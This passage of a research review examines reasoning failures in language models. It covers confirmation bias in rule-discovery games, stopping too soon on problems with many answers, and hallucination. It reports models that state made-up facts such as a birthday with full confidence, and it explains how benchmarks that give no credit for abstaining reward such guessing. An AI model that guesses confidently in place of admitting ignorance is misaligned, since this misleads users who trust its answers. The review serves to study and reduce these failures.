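A good remedy should therefore change both the hypotheses a model considers and the tests it runs. Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed two methods that do this in people.

In Dual-Goal, the player has to describe two rules instead of one, the hidden rule for triples called DAX and another for all other triples, called MED. Gale and Ball (2006), in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2–4–6 task*, put human success at about 20% in the standard game and over 60% in this version.

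According to Klayman and Ha, people who play the DAX and MED version still prefer compatible tests, but they treat MED as a second hypothesis and test it the same way. A triple that someone expects to be MED is an incompatible test of their DAX rule, so the same preference now produces the evidence they need.

The contrast between the two rules seems to matter more than their number. *Opposites in Reasoning Processes* describes an experiment in which people also saw an example of a MED triple. About 75% succeeded when the example was 6, 4, 2, which differs from 2, 4, 6 only in direction. The success rate was 36% with 9, 8, 1, which also has uneven steps, and 20% with 4, 4, 4, which draws attention to whether the numbers are equal.

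In Think-in-Opposites, the player picks one property of the example, reverses it and tests whether the new triple still fits the rule. For 2, 4, 6, changing "even" to "odd" could give 1, 3, 5, which fits, so evenness does not matter. If the player instead changes "increasing" to "decreasing", the triple becomes 6, 4, 2. This does not fit, so direction probably matters. Each reversal gives the player a hypothesis they might not have considered.

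Branchini, Burro and Bianchi (2023), in *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process*, taught the method with shapes instead of numbers to avoid giving away properties such as "odd" or "descending". Trained participants found the rule more often and sooner than untrained ones. But the training also made people look closely at the example, which alone might have explained the improvement. Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025), in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, therefore added a group that only listed the properties. Thinking in opposites nearly doubled the success rate. Participants who did so repeated the same hypothesis less often and were more aware that direction mattered, though they did not test more triples.

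The table shows what the two methods did for language models. The ratio is again incompatible to compatible tests.

| | Success: plain | Dual-Goal | Opposites | Ratio: plain | Dual-Goal | Opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thinking mode** | | | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 40% | 36% | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 58% | 48% | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 60% | 61% | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
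| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 35% | 50% | 46% | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 58% | 59% | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 78% | 78% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| **No thinking** | | | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 8% | 6% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 13% | 29% | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 10% | 36% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 20% | 38% | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
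| GPT-4o | 11% | 14% | 16% | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

Jhaveri and colleagues report that average success rose from 42% to 56%. These figures match the six settings with thinking mode, where both Think-in-Opposites and Dual-Goal helped every model. In the five settings without thinking mode, average success rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites but fell to 13% with Dual-Goal.

Dual-Goal hurt performance before the first test. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B's first guess was right in 22.5% of games under the plain instructions and in 10% under Dual-Goal, which required it to state two rules. Under Dual-Goal, it never found the rule after a wrong first guess. Describing a rule and its opposite in one short reply may be too much for a model that cannot work them out first.

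In Jhaveri and colleagues' own figures, the gains from Dual-Goal appear to be concentrated in rules about signs, such as "all negative", although the researchers also conclude that the gains are not concentrated in one type of rule. In thinking mode, average success on sign rules rose from 14% to 72%. These rules accounted for 15 of the 80 games but about 70% of the overall gain. Success on rules about number properties, such as "all prime", fell from 65% to 57%.

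The contrast between DAX and MED may explain this, since "negative" has an obvious opposite and "prime" does not. But Think-in-Opposites, which asks for opposites directly, raised success on the sign rules by only 11 points. Its gains were more even across rule types, ranging from 7 to 24 points.

The Think-in-Opposites prompt also explicitly told the model to "test triples that both confirm and contradict your current idea", so part of the rise in the ratio may come simply from models following instructions.

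A further experiment separates the choice of tests from the search for hypotheses. Jhaveri and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models in thinking mode a list of possible rules and allowed them only four tests. Think-in-Opposites more than doubled the ratio of the 14B and 32B models, to about 2, but the 14B model's success rate stayed at 79% and the 32B model's rose only from 77% to 79%. Only the 8B model gained much, from 69% to 78%. Jhaveri and colleagues think the game had become too easy for the method to matter. The method may also help mainly by suggesting new hypotheses, which a model with a list does not need.

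### Training the habit into a model

A prompt helps only when someone remembers to use it, so Jhaveri and colleagues tried to make the habit permanent. They had a "teacher" model play 1,600 games with the Think-in-Opposites prompt and collected all 72,000 of its tests, with the reasoning behind them and including those from lost games. They then trained a "student" model to produce the same tests after the plain prompt. The students played new games with different rules:

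| Student | Teacher | Success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | itself, with Opposites | 35% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, plain | 44% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, with Opposites | 59% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 41% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | itself, with Opposites | 64% | 0.33 |

The training worked about as well as the prompt. However, the 8B model doubled its success just by copying the 32B model's plain tests, with no reliable change in its ratio. Much of what a small model learns from a larger one is therefore not a readiness to refute its guesses. Jhaveri and colleagues also did not train a model on its own plain tests, so practice at the game may account for some of the gain.

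To see whether the habit carried over to another task, they used the Blicket test, which psychologists designed to study causal reasoning in children. Some of the objects in a room are "blickets", and a machine turns on when the right combination of blickets is on top of it. The player has to find out which objects are blickets and whether the machine needs all of them, at least one or exactly one.

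The 32B model, trained only on the number game, went from 57% to 77% on this test, and its ratio rose from 0.54 to 0.88. The prompt itself, adapted to the new task, reached 86%. The 8B model improved only from 32% to 34%, which could be chance.

Jhaveri and colleagues also gave the models competition mathematics problems, told them when an answer was wrong and let them try again up to five times. Here the smaller model gained more from training. The trained 8B model eventually solved 60% of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 33% for the untrained one, and 40% of a harder set called Beyond AIME, compared with 30%. The 32B model's gains, from 73% to 80% on AIME 2025 and from 52% to 54% on Beyond AIME, were too small to be reliable.

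The 8B model solved eight more problems on AIME 2025. This gain may come as much from searching more widely for solutions as from looking for evidence against an answer. The models also did not have to detect their own errors, because the researchers told them each time that their answer was wrong.

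## Stopping too soon on problems with many correct answers

In the number game, a model learned after every test whether its numbers fitted the rule, so a surprising result could make it drop a wrong guess. A model that has to list every solution to a problem gets no such feedback when it stops early, because every solution it lists can be correct even though it is wrong to claim that the list is complete.

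Problems with many correct answers are a good test for premature commitment. A researcher who knows all the solutions can compare the share the model found with the model's confidence. A model that finds some of the solutions has shown that it can solve the problem, so a short list given with high confidence suggests that it stopped searching too soon.

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, built a set of these tasks called MuSoBench. One problem gives the numbers 8, 14, 16, 18, 22, 25, 38, 40, 45 and 48 and asks for every subset that adds up to 62. There are five:

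$$14+48 \qquad 22+40 \qquad 8+14+40 \qquad 8+16+38 \qquad 8+14+18+22$$

Suppose a model tries only pairs. It finds 14 + 48 and 22 + 40, writes that there are two solutions, and rates its confidence at 95%. Both subsets are correct, so its precision (the share of listed answers that are correct) is 1. Its recall (the share of all correct answers that it listed) is 2/5, or 0.4. The gap between confidence and recall is 0.55. Guan and colleagues calculate expected calibration error (ECE) from such gaps, using recall in place of accuracy.

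Anyone can check the two subsets by adding up the numbers in each. Checking that no other subset was missed requires another search, for example by going through the possible largest numbers in turn. If the largest is 48, the rest must add up to 14; if it is 40, the rest must add up to 22, and so on.

The model's stated confidence may not be an estimate of recall. Guan and colleagues asked for its "confidence in the proposed answer", which could mean confidence that the listed subsets are correct. In the example, that reading would remove almost the whole gap. If the rating is instead the chance that the list is complete, the true overconfidence is at least as large as the measured one, because the share of complete lists can never exceed the average recall.

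### Short and long reasoning

MuSoBench has 700 subset-sum problems and 1,000 timetabling problems. In timetabling, the model has to give each course a time and a room without double-booking any room or teacher. A program found all the solutions in advance. Guan and colleagues compared three models that reason briefly (Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini) with three that reason at length (Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini).

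On timetabling, all three models that reasoned briefly had high confidence but low recall, and their ECE was above 78%. Long reasoning raised recall and cut the ECE by at least 18% in each pair, leaving it below 10% for o4-mini but still above 56% for the two open models. As the problems became more complex, the models that reasoned at length became less confident, while those that reasoned briefly stayed confident even as their recall fell.

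Only the Qwen pair compares a model with itself, so differences in training may explain part of the improvement in the other two pairs. The limit of 20,480 tokens per reply may also explain some of the low recall. The team grouped problems by number of solutions, in ranges such as 1–50 and 51–100. If the ten timetabling levels continue in steps of 50, the hardest problems have up to 500 solutions. At roughly 60 tokens per timetable, listing all 500 would take about 30,000 tokens. A model that runs out of tokens has not settled on an answer too early, but it is still overconfident if it then gives its partial list a high rating.

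Most of the strongest models of 2026 still tend to miss solutions. *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 195 long logic puzzles in Chinese, many of which require finding or counting all possible cases. A model classified the errors, and missing or extra cases made up 50% to 64% of each tested model's total. GPT-5.6 Sol made the two mistakes about equally often, but the other six missed valid cases 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as they added invalid ones.

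Claude Opus 5 seems to have stopped too soon on many of these puzzles. On the hardest third, its right answers followed a median of 73,400 tokens of reasoning, and its wrong answers a median of only 9,500. For GLM-5.3 and Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, wrong answers followed longer reasoning than right ones, so a short chain of thought is not a reliable sign of a wrong answer in every model.

### Which remedies find more solutions

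Guan and colleagues tried several remedies on MuSoBench. Raising the temperature had little effect on recall or ECE. It varied the wording of the replies but did not make the models search more widely.

Adding the line "Wait, there may be other solutions" after the first answer worked better. It raised precision and recall for models that reasoned briefly, and it improved calibration on timetabling but not on subset-sum. Most of the lists were incomplete, so the hint was usually true. The team did not try it on complete lists, where it could lead a model to invent solutions.

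The wording of the follow-up prompt seems to matter. When a different prompt told models to recheck their answers and either leave them unchanged or write out a full new list, the models that reason briefly found less than 0.3% of all solutions, and the others found only 0.5% to 3%. Some models also lost most of their correct answers. DeepSeek-V3 kept only 7% of its correct timetables, yet Guan and colleagues credit it with correcting 99% of its errors, because their measure counts any wrong answer missing from the second list as corrected.

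More rounds of reflection also helped. When the team interrupted long chains of thought at set points, recall was higher and confidence lower after more rounds. Work on problems with a single answer suggests that more reflection eventually stops helping. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), repeated prompts to "wait" and think again first raised accuracy and then lowered it.

*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models get stuck in "attractors", sets of answers that they rarely leave once they reach them. When models revised their answers over many rounds, 53.8% of runs across 27 combinations of model, method and test were in an attractor within four rounds. An attractor is harmless if it contains the right answer, but the researchers estimate that at least 7.7% of attractors held only wrong answers to problems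 the model could have solved. Switching between two models during the run lowered the share of trapped runs by 21.2 percentage points, because one model's attractor doesn't necessarily trap the other.

Separate runs avoid this problem because no run sees another's answers. *ParaThinker* (2025) supports this approach with an experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which recovered less often the longer the flawed opening it had to continue. Guan and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B 32 times in thinking mode and combined all the different answers into one list:

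| | Precision | Recall | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetabling, one run | 54.88% | 9.99% | 77.23% |
| Timetabling, 32 runs pooled | 74.04% | 49.55% | 64.32% |
| Subset-sum, one run | 85.98% | 21.24% | 68.31% |
| Subset-sum, 32 runs pooled | 72.75% | 51.40% | 65.43% |

Pooling raised recall fivefold on timetabling, at 32 times the cost. But if each run had found a random tenth of the solutions to every problem, the pooled list would have contained nearly all of them:

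$$1 - (1 - 0.0999)^{32} \approx 0.97$$

The actual figure was about half that. Either the runs kept finding the same solutions, or almost every run failed on some problems, perhaps for lack of space.

Overconfidence alone cannot produce the pooled ECE of 64%. With an average recall of 49.55%, even a model with 100% confidence in every list would be overconfident by only 50.45 points. If the two figures cover the same problems, confidence must have been below recall on some of them. The pooling method may be responsible. Guan and colleagues weighted confidence by how many runs gave an answer, so a correct timetable that only three runs found received little weight.

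How often a model repeats an answer is a poor guide to whether it is correct when a question has several correct answers. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) asked models for any one correct answer to factual questions. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B increased from 48.0% to 61.7%, but confidence based on output consistency fell from 51.3% to 35.9% because the model's responses were spread across more correct answers.

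A program can also do the searching. *HyperLogic* includes 100 harder puzzles on which no model scored above 16% by reasoning alone. When the models could write and run code, their scores rose by 17 to 40 points, and the best reached 55.7%. Code can go through every case, but the model still has to translate the puzzle into code correctly.

### The cognitive-rigidity hypothesis

Guan and colleagues explain the short lists by what they call cognitive rigidity, meaning that the model's middle layers lock onto one line of reasoning too early. Their evidence comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes a new one. If token $t$ gives a share $p_{t,j}$ of its attention to earlier token $j$, its attention entropy is

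$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j}$$

The entropy is zero when all the attention goes to one token and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when attention is spread evenly over $n$ tokens. In layers 15 to 30 of Qwen3-8B, entropy was higher with thinking mode on, which the team takes as a sign of flexibility. Around layer 35, near the end of the network, it was lower with thinking mode on. One heading in the paper reverses the middle-layer result, attributing low entropy to thinking mode, the less overconfident setting. This is probably a slip, because the text below the heading reports higher entropy, as the hypothesis requires.

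The evidence would be weak even without the slip. It comes from only one model. Thinking mode also makes the text much longer, and the maximum entropy rises with length, from 6.2 for 500 tokens to 8.5 for 5,000. Attention may therefore spread out simply because there are more tokens to attend to. Guan and colleagues mention no correction for length, and they did not test whether changing the entropy helps the model find more solutions.

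Spread-out attention is not always a good sign either. *S³* (2026) compares attention in layers 32 to 35 across four variants of a model. The variant with the most concentrated attention reasoned more efficiently, while the one with the most spread-out attention wrote the longest chains and hallucinated most. This is compatible with Guan and colleagues' result for the last layers, but it makes entropy hard to interpret as a general measure of flexibility.

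If a model locks onto one solution, it should have trouble finding the others. Hou and Tang (2026) tested this in *Many Solutions, One Answer* with puzzles that have two, four or six known solutions. The model must assign five entities to five values, given facts such as "E1 is not in V2", and needs to give only one valid solution. The task therefore shows which solution a model tends to give, but not whether the model wrongly concludes that there are no others.

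All six open models returned a default solution far more often than chance would predict. But when Hou and Tang added facts that left only a different solution, the models usually found it. On problems with six solutions, three models gave one particular solution in only 4% to 10% of replies without added facts, but in 95% to 100% of cases when the facts ruled out the other five. Added facts make a puzzle easier, so this shows only that the models can reach that solution, not that they considered it when answering without those facts.

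In another test, the researchers left an earlier answer in the conversation with OLMo, a model with 32 billion parameters. OLMo then repeated that answer 15 to 33 points more often, but its success at finding the other solutions when cued changed by less than one point. This result does not fit rigidity in the strict sense well, because the earlier answer did not make the other solutions harder to find.

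### Why the same solution comes first

Hou and Tang suggest that models behave as if they search in a fixed order and report the first complete solution. In one puzzle, E1 can take only V1 or V3, and either choice determines the rest of the solution. A search that tries values in the order the prompt lists them will always return the solution with V1 if the list runs from V1 to V5, and the solution with V3 if V3 is listed before V1.

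The rule that best predicted the defaults was to fill the entity with the fewest options first and try its values in the stated order. Hou and Tang fixed their predictions for new puzzles before running the models. Where this rule and a simple search by name disagreed, the rule matched 42% to 48% of the replies from the three main models, the search by name matched 11% to 16%, and many replies fit neither. The rule describes which answers the models give, but Hou and Tang do not claim that the models compute them this way.

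They then tried to make the answers more varied. If $q(w)$ is the share of valid replies that give solution $w$, and there are $B$ solutions, breadth is

$$\frac{1}{B\sum_w q(w)^2}$$

If a problem has four solutions, a model that always gives the same one has a breadth of 25%, and a model that gives each equally often has a breadth of 100%. A model that gives one solution 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time has a breadth of 48%.

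| Change to the request | Models tested | Change in breadth (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the facts and relabel the values | 6 | +28 to +43 |
| State a random search order | 5 | +26 to +49 |
| List all solutions, then choose one at random | 3 | +24, +22 and −10 |
| Raise the temperature by 0.25 | 3 | +2 to +7 |
| Ask for a random choice | 5 | −3 to +2 |

On problems with six solutions, shuffling the text raised the breadth of Qwen3-1.7B's answers from 41% to 77%, while the share of valid replies barely changed, from 98% to 97%. Shuffling also worked better than Verbalized Sampling, a prompt that asks for several answers with probabilities. But in a calendar task, where most models gave the earliest possible meeting time, shuffling did not broaden the answers, presumably because the order of times does not depend on the text.

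*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) found that people's answers varied more than those of three leading models on 100 puzzles with three to eight solutions. On a scale from 0 (always the same solution) to 1 (all solutions equally often), people averaged 0.82, Claude Opus 4.8 0.48, Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.45 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.29. A higher reasoning setting did not reliably make the models' answers more varied. But the human figure combines many people's answers, while each model figure comes from repeated runs of one model. Each person could have a fixed habit, so the result does not show that individual people consider more options.

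### Telling a model to consider alternatives

Asking a model to choose at random had almost no effect, possibly because it doesn't change the order in which the model finds solutions. Instructions that change how the model searches had a much larger effect. Think-in-Opposites may have helped in the number game for the same reason, since it gave models exact instructions for constructing an alternative.

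Having models list the solutions first gave results as uneven as those of Dual-Goal. It broadened the answers of OLMo and gpt-oss-20b but narrowed those of Qwen3-1.7B, and it lowered OLMo's share of valid replies by 20.5 points. When the three models simply listed all the solutions they could find, the one that the search rule predicted came first in 70% to 80% of the lists with at least two valid solutions, so a model that picks the first item will often give the answer it would have given without the list.

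Asking for "a different solution" after each answer was more dependable. In four models, the first two answers together covered 56% to 61% of the solutions on the symbolic puzzles. Two separate requests covered less, even with shuffling. Asking for a different solution rules out the answers the model has already given, so the model cannot repeat its default.

Training can make listing answers more reliable. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give several answers in one reply and rewarded it for each correct one. On programming tasks, it wrote an average of 1.35 correct programs per reply, compared with 0.95 for a conventionally trained version with the same prompt. On medical diagnoses, its first answer was right 42% of the time. The conventional version scored 50% when it gave one answer at a time and 42% when the prompt asked for several,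 so the loss seems to come from giving several answers rather than from the new training.

A model that always offers alternatives would offer them even when a request has only one valid answer, like the models that recommended driving to the car wash to buy a gift card. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) designed a reward to discourage this. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to list the possible meanings of a request, with an answer for each. When a request had several valid answers, the reward was recall, so leaving one out lowered it. The reward was precision when there was only one valid answer, so giving that answer with two extra alternatives earned a third of the full reward.

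## Guessing when the answer is unknown

For some questions, a model's only right reply is that it does not know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. The model gave a different date in each of three attempts: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. A user who asked only once would see a precise date and no sign that it was a guess.

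The team, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explains such answers in two steps. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to continue large amounts of text, which leads to false statements even if all the text is true. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most of the tests that developers care about reward guessing.

### Why true text still leads to false statements

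The argument about pretraining compares writing true statements with recognising them. Among all plausible statements of one kind, such as those about people's birthdays, let $V$ be the set of valid ones and $E$ the set of errors. The model writes statement $x$ with probability $\hat p(x)$. The statement's share of the training text is $p(x)$, which is zero for every error.

Any such model can also serve as a classifier that labels statements valid or invalid. It labels a statement valid if $\hat p(x)$ is greater than $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. The test for this classifier takes half its statements from the training text and half at random from the errors. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the share of test statements it mislabels, and $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model writes an error, then

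$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$$

where $A$ is the set of statements that the classifier labels valid.

The proof is short. Every error in $A$ has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the share of errors that the classifier mislabels cannot exceed the probability that the model writes one of them:

$$\frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|} \le \hat p(E \cap A)$$

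The share of training text that it mislabels is $1 - p(A)$, which is at most $1 - \hat p(A) + \delta$. Here $1 - \hat p(A)$ is the probability that the model writes something outside $A$. That can be an error or one of at most $|V|$ valid statements, each with a probability of $1/|E|$ or less. Therefore

$$1 - p(A) \le \hat p(E \setminus A) + \frac{|V|}{|E|} + \delta$$

Each half of the test has equal weight, so the left sides of the two inequalities add up to $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, and the right sides add up to $\text{err} + |V|/|E| + \delta$.

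Suppose a model has learned nothing about a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date invalid. It misclassifies only the true birthday, which makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.5. Since $A$ is empty, $\delta$ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 0.9973, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is the same to four decimal places.

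The bound has a factor of 2 because a classifier that has learned nothing mislabels half of the test examples, whereas a model that has learned nothing can be wrong almost every time. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. For yes-or-no questions it is 1, which makes the bound useless, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple choice.

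The remaining term, $\delta$, measures a weak form of miscalibration. It is zero if the model writes the statements in $A$ exactly as often as they occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model that wrote these statements too often or too rarely could improve its fit to the text just by scaling their probabilities up or down. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be close to 1, since that reply is rare in ordinary text. A base model therefore makes errors partly because it imitates its training text well.

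Later training can worsen this calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning. Similarly, in Huang and colleagues' five pairs of models, the assistants made far more confident errors than the base models.

### What facts seen once reveal

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that knows a thousand of them still cannot work out another person's. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts a model will lack by using the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer.

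Suppose a tiny training text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two obscure people once each. The singleton rate, the share of mentions whose birthday appears only once, is 2/10, or 20%. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate the chance that the next mention will be of someone whose birthday has not come up yet. The model can only guess that person's birthday or abstain.

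For facts with no pattern, the team proves that with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, and $N$ is the number of training examples. For birthdays, $2/364$ is about 0.005. With 100 million examples, the term with $N$ is about 0.015, so a calibrated model with a singleton rate of 20% must err at least 18% of the time. With only 10,000 examples that term is 0.90, and the bound says nothing.

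The bound uses facts that appear once in the training text to estimate how many other facts the text left out. It doesn't imply that models get the once-seen facts wrong, and a model may well remember a birthday it has seen once. The bound also assumes that people ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when this assumption fails.

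The paper also describes sources of error other than missing facts. One is a model poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which contains one, while DeepSeek-R1 counts reliably because it spells out the word in its chain of thought. Another source is questions unlike those in the training text, such as whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. As with the car-wash question, a familiar association suggests the wrong answer. Models can also repeat falsehoods from their training text, as they may have done with the seahorse emoji.

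### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it lacks a fact. According to Kalai and colleagues, most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of $p$, so even guessing a birthday at random scores 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than abstaining does.

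Tests that give no credit for abstaining or for wrong answers reward guessing, by students and language models alike. If two models have the same knowledge, one that always guesses will score higher on these tests than one that abstains when unsure, although the second is more trustworthy. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, on which an abstention may still score lower than an answer rated as fair that contains a hallucination.

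Test scores influence models because developers keep the training methods that raise those scores. Reinforcement learning can also encourage guessing directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning did this on the Countdown puzzles by rewarding only correct final answers.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers. If the penalty is $k$, the expected score for answering is

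$$p \times 1 - (1-p) \times k$$

This is greater than zero, the score for abstaining, when $p/(1-p) > k$. If a model should answer only when it is more than $t$ confident, the two options must be worth the same at $p = t$, which gives

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A guess that is 60% likely to be right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. An answer that is 80% likely to be right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. (The preprint lists the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The table shows how the value of the 60% guess changes with the threshold:

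| Threshold $t$ | Penalty | Expected score of a 60% guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Penalties for wrong answers are not new in hallucination research or school exams. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold in the question itself, so that one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. If the question doesn't state the penalty, a model that guesses more will score higher under some penalties, and a model that abstains more will score higher under others. They also want to add thresholds to the tests developers already use, such as SWE-bench, which grades software fixes. A separate hallucination test would have little influence if all the others still rewarded guessing.

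Unlike training for accurate stated confidence, the method does not require the model to state a probability. But the model still needs to estimate its chance of being right accurately. If it treats guesses that are right 60% of the time as 95% certain, it will give them even at a threshold of 0.9.

### Objections to the account

Several researchers argue that no change in training or grading can eliminate hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) gives a proof by diagonalisation. The proof lists all possible models and inputs, then defines the right answer to the first input as something other than the first model's output, the right answer to the second input as something other than the second model's output, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. The paper also cites the halting problem, the question of whether a given program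 will ever stop, which no algorithm can answer correctly in every case.

Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator, and answer "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, though it would not be very useful. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, makes the same point and adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

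The two sides count different things as hallucinations. In their proofs, Mohsin and colleagues count any output that differs from the right answer, and in the proof about the halting problem, the model may output only 0 or 1. Their results show that no model can answer every question correctly, but a model that may abstain need not state anything false.

Search tools reduce hallucinations by letting a model look up facts such as a birthday, but right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. Searching also doesn't help a model that miscounts letters.

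The claim that better grading would reduce hallucinations is harder to defend, because Kalai and colleagues base it on an argument about incentives, not an experiment. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested a version of it by training Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning on factual questions that came with a threshold $t$. A right answer earned $1-t$, a wrong one lost $t$, and an abstention earned zero. These are Kalai and colleagues' scores multiplied by $1-t$, so the incentive is the same. The training brought no consistent gains.

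Terven and colleagues trained an add-on to a language model to estimate whether a proposed answer was right, and the system showed the answer only if the estimate exceeded a threshold. This selector worked better than a filter based on the original model's recalibrated confidence. On questions from TriviaQA, the selector answered 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for the filter, and 14.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 23.0%. On another set of questions, NQ-Open, it beat the filter but still scored lower than a system that always abstains.

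This is only weak evidence against the incentive account, because the reinforcement learning used 504 questions, about a quarter as many as the selector's training, and a larger run might have succeeded. The result still suggests that a penalty alone may not be enough, because a model must also learn to tell the questions it can answer from those it can't.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") are crude. A reply can also leave out a doubtful detail, ask a question, or say "sometime in autumn" instead of naming a day. Their scheme counts a long biography as a single error whether it contains one false statement or twenty. These simplifications do not affect the basic incentive to guess, but they make it harder to design fair penalties for the long replies people often ask for.

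### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

The statistical account does not describe what happens inside a model when it guesses. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found part of a mechanism by tracing the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked at features, which are patterns of internal activity that go with particular kinds of content. As *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* summarises their result, the model tends to refuse by default, and features that represent a "known entity" suppress that tendency.

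When someone asks about an unfamiliar person, the model declines to answer by default. A well-known name activates "known entity" features, which suppress this refusal and allow an answer. The researchers suggest that hallucinations often arise when the refusal is suppressed by mistake, for instance because the name is familiar but the model lacks the particular fact.

In their paper, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, which he completed in 2001. GPT-4o named the right university, Carnegie Mellon, but gave the wrong title and the year 2002. DeepSeek and Llama gave other titles, the wrong universities, and the years 2005 and 2007. GPT-4o evidently had some information about Kalai, which may have been enough to suppress a refusal. This is a guess, because nobody traced the models' internal activity behind these answers.

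In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) provide causal evidence from other models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into many separate directions, and found directions that indicate whether the model can recall facts about an entity such as an athlete or a film. Steering the model along these directions made it refuse to answer questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about unfamiliar entities that it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

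A model can recognise an entity and still be wrong about it. In Arabic, the small model Gemma 2 2B confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* found that steering still works in this case. The mechanism therefore seems to respond to whether the model has an answer about an entity, true or false.

### The margin between answering and abstaining

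Familiar names cannot explain every unsupported answer, because many unanswerable questions do not depend on a name. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mix of answerable questions and unanswerable ones of this kind. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, some came with a passage that did not contain the answer, and some required several documents, one of which was missing.

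For each question, they measured the model's preference just before it wrote its first token:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

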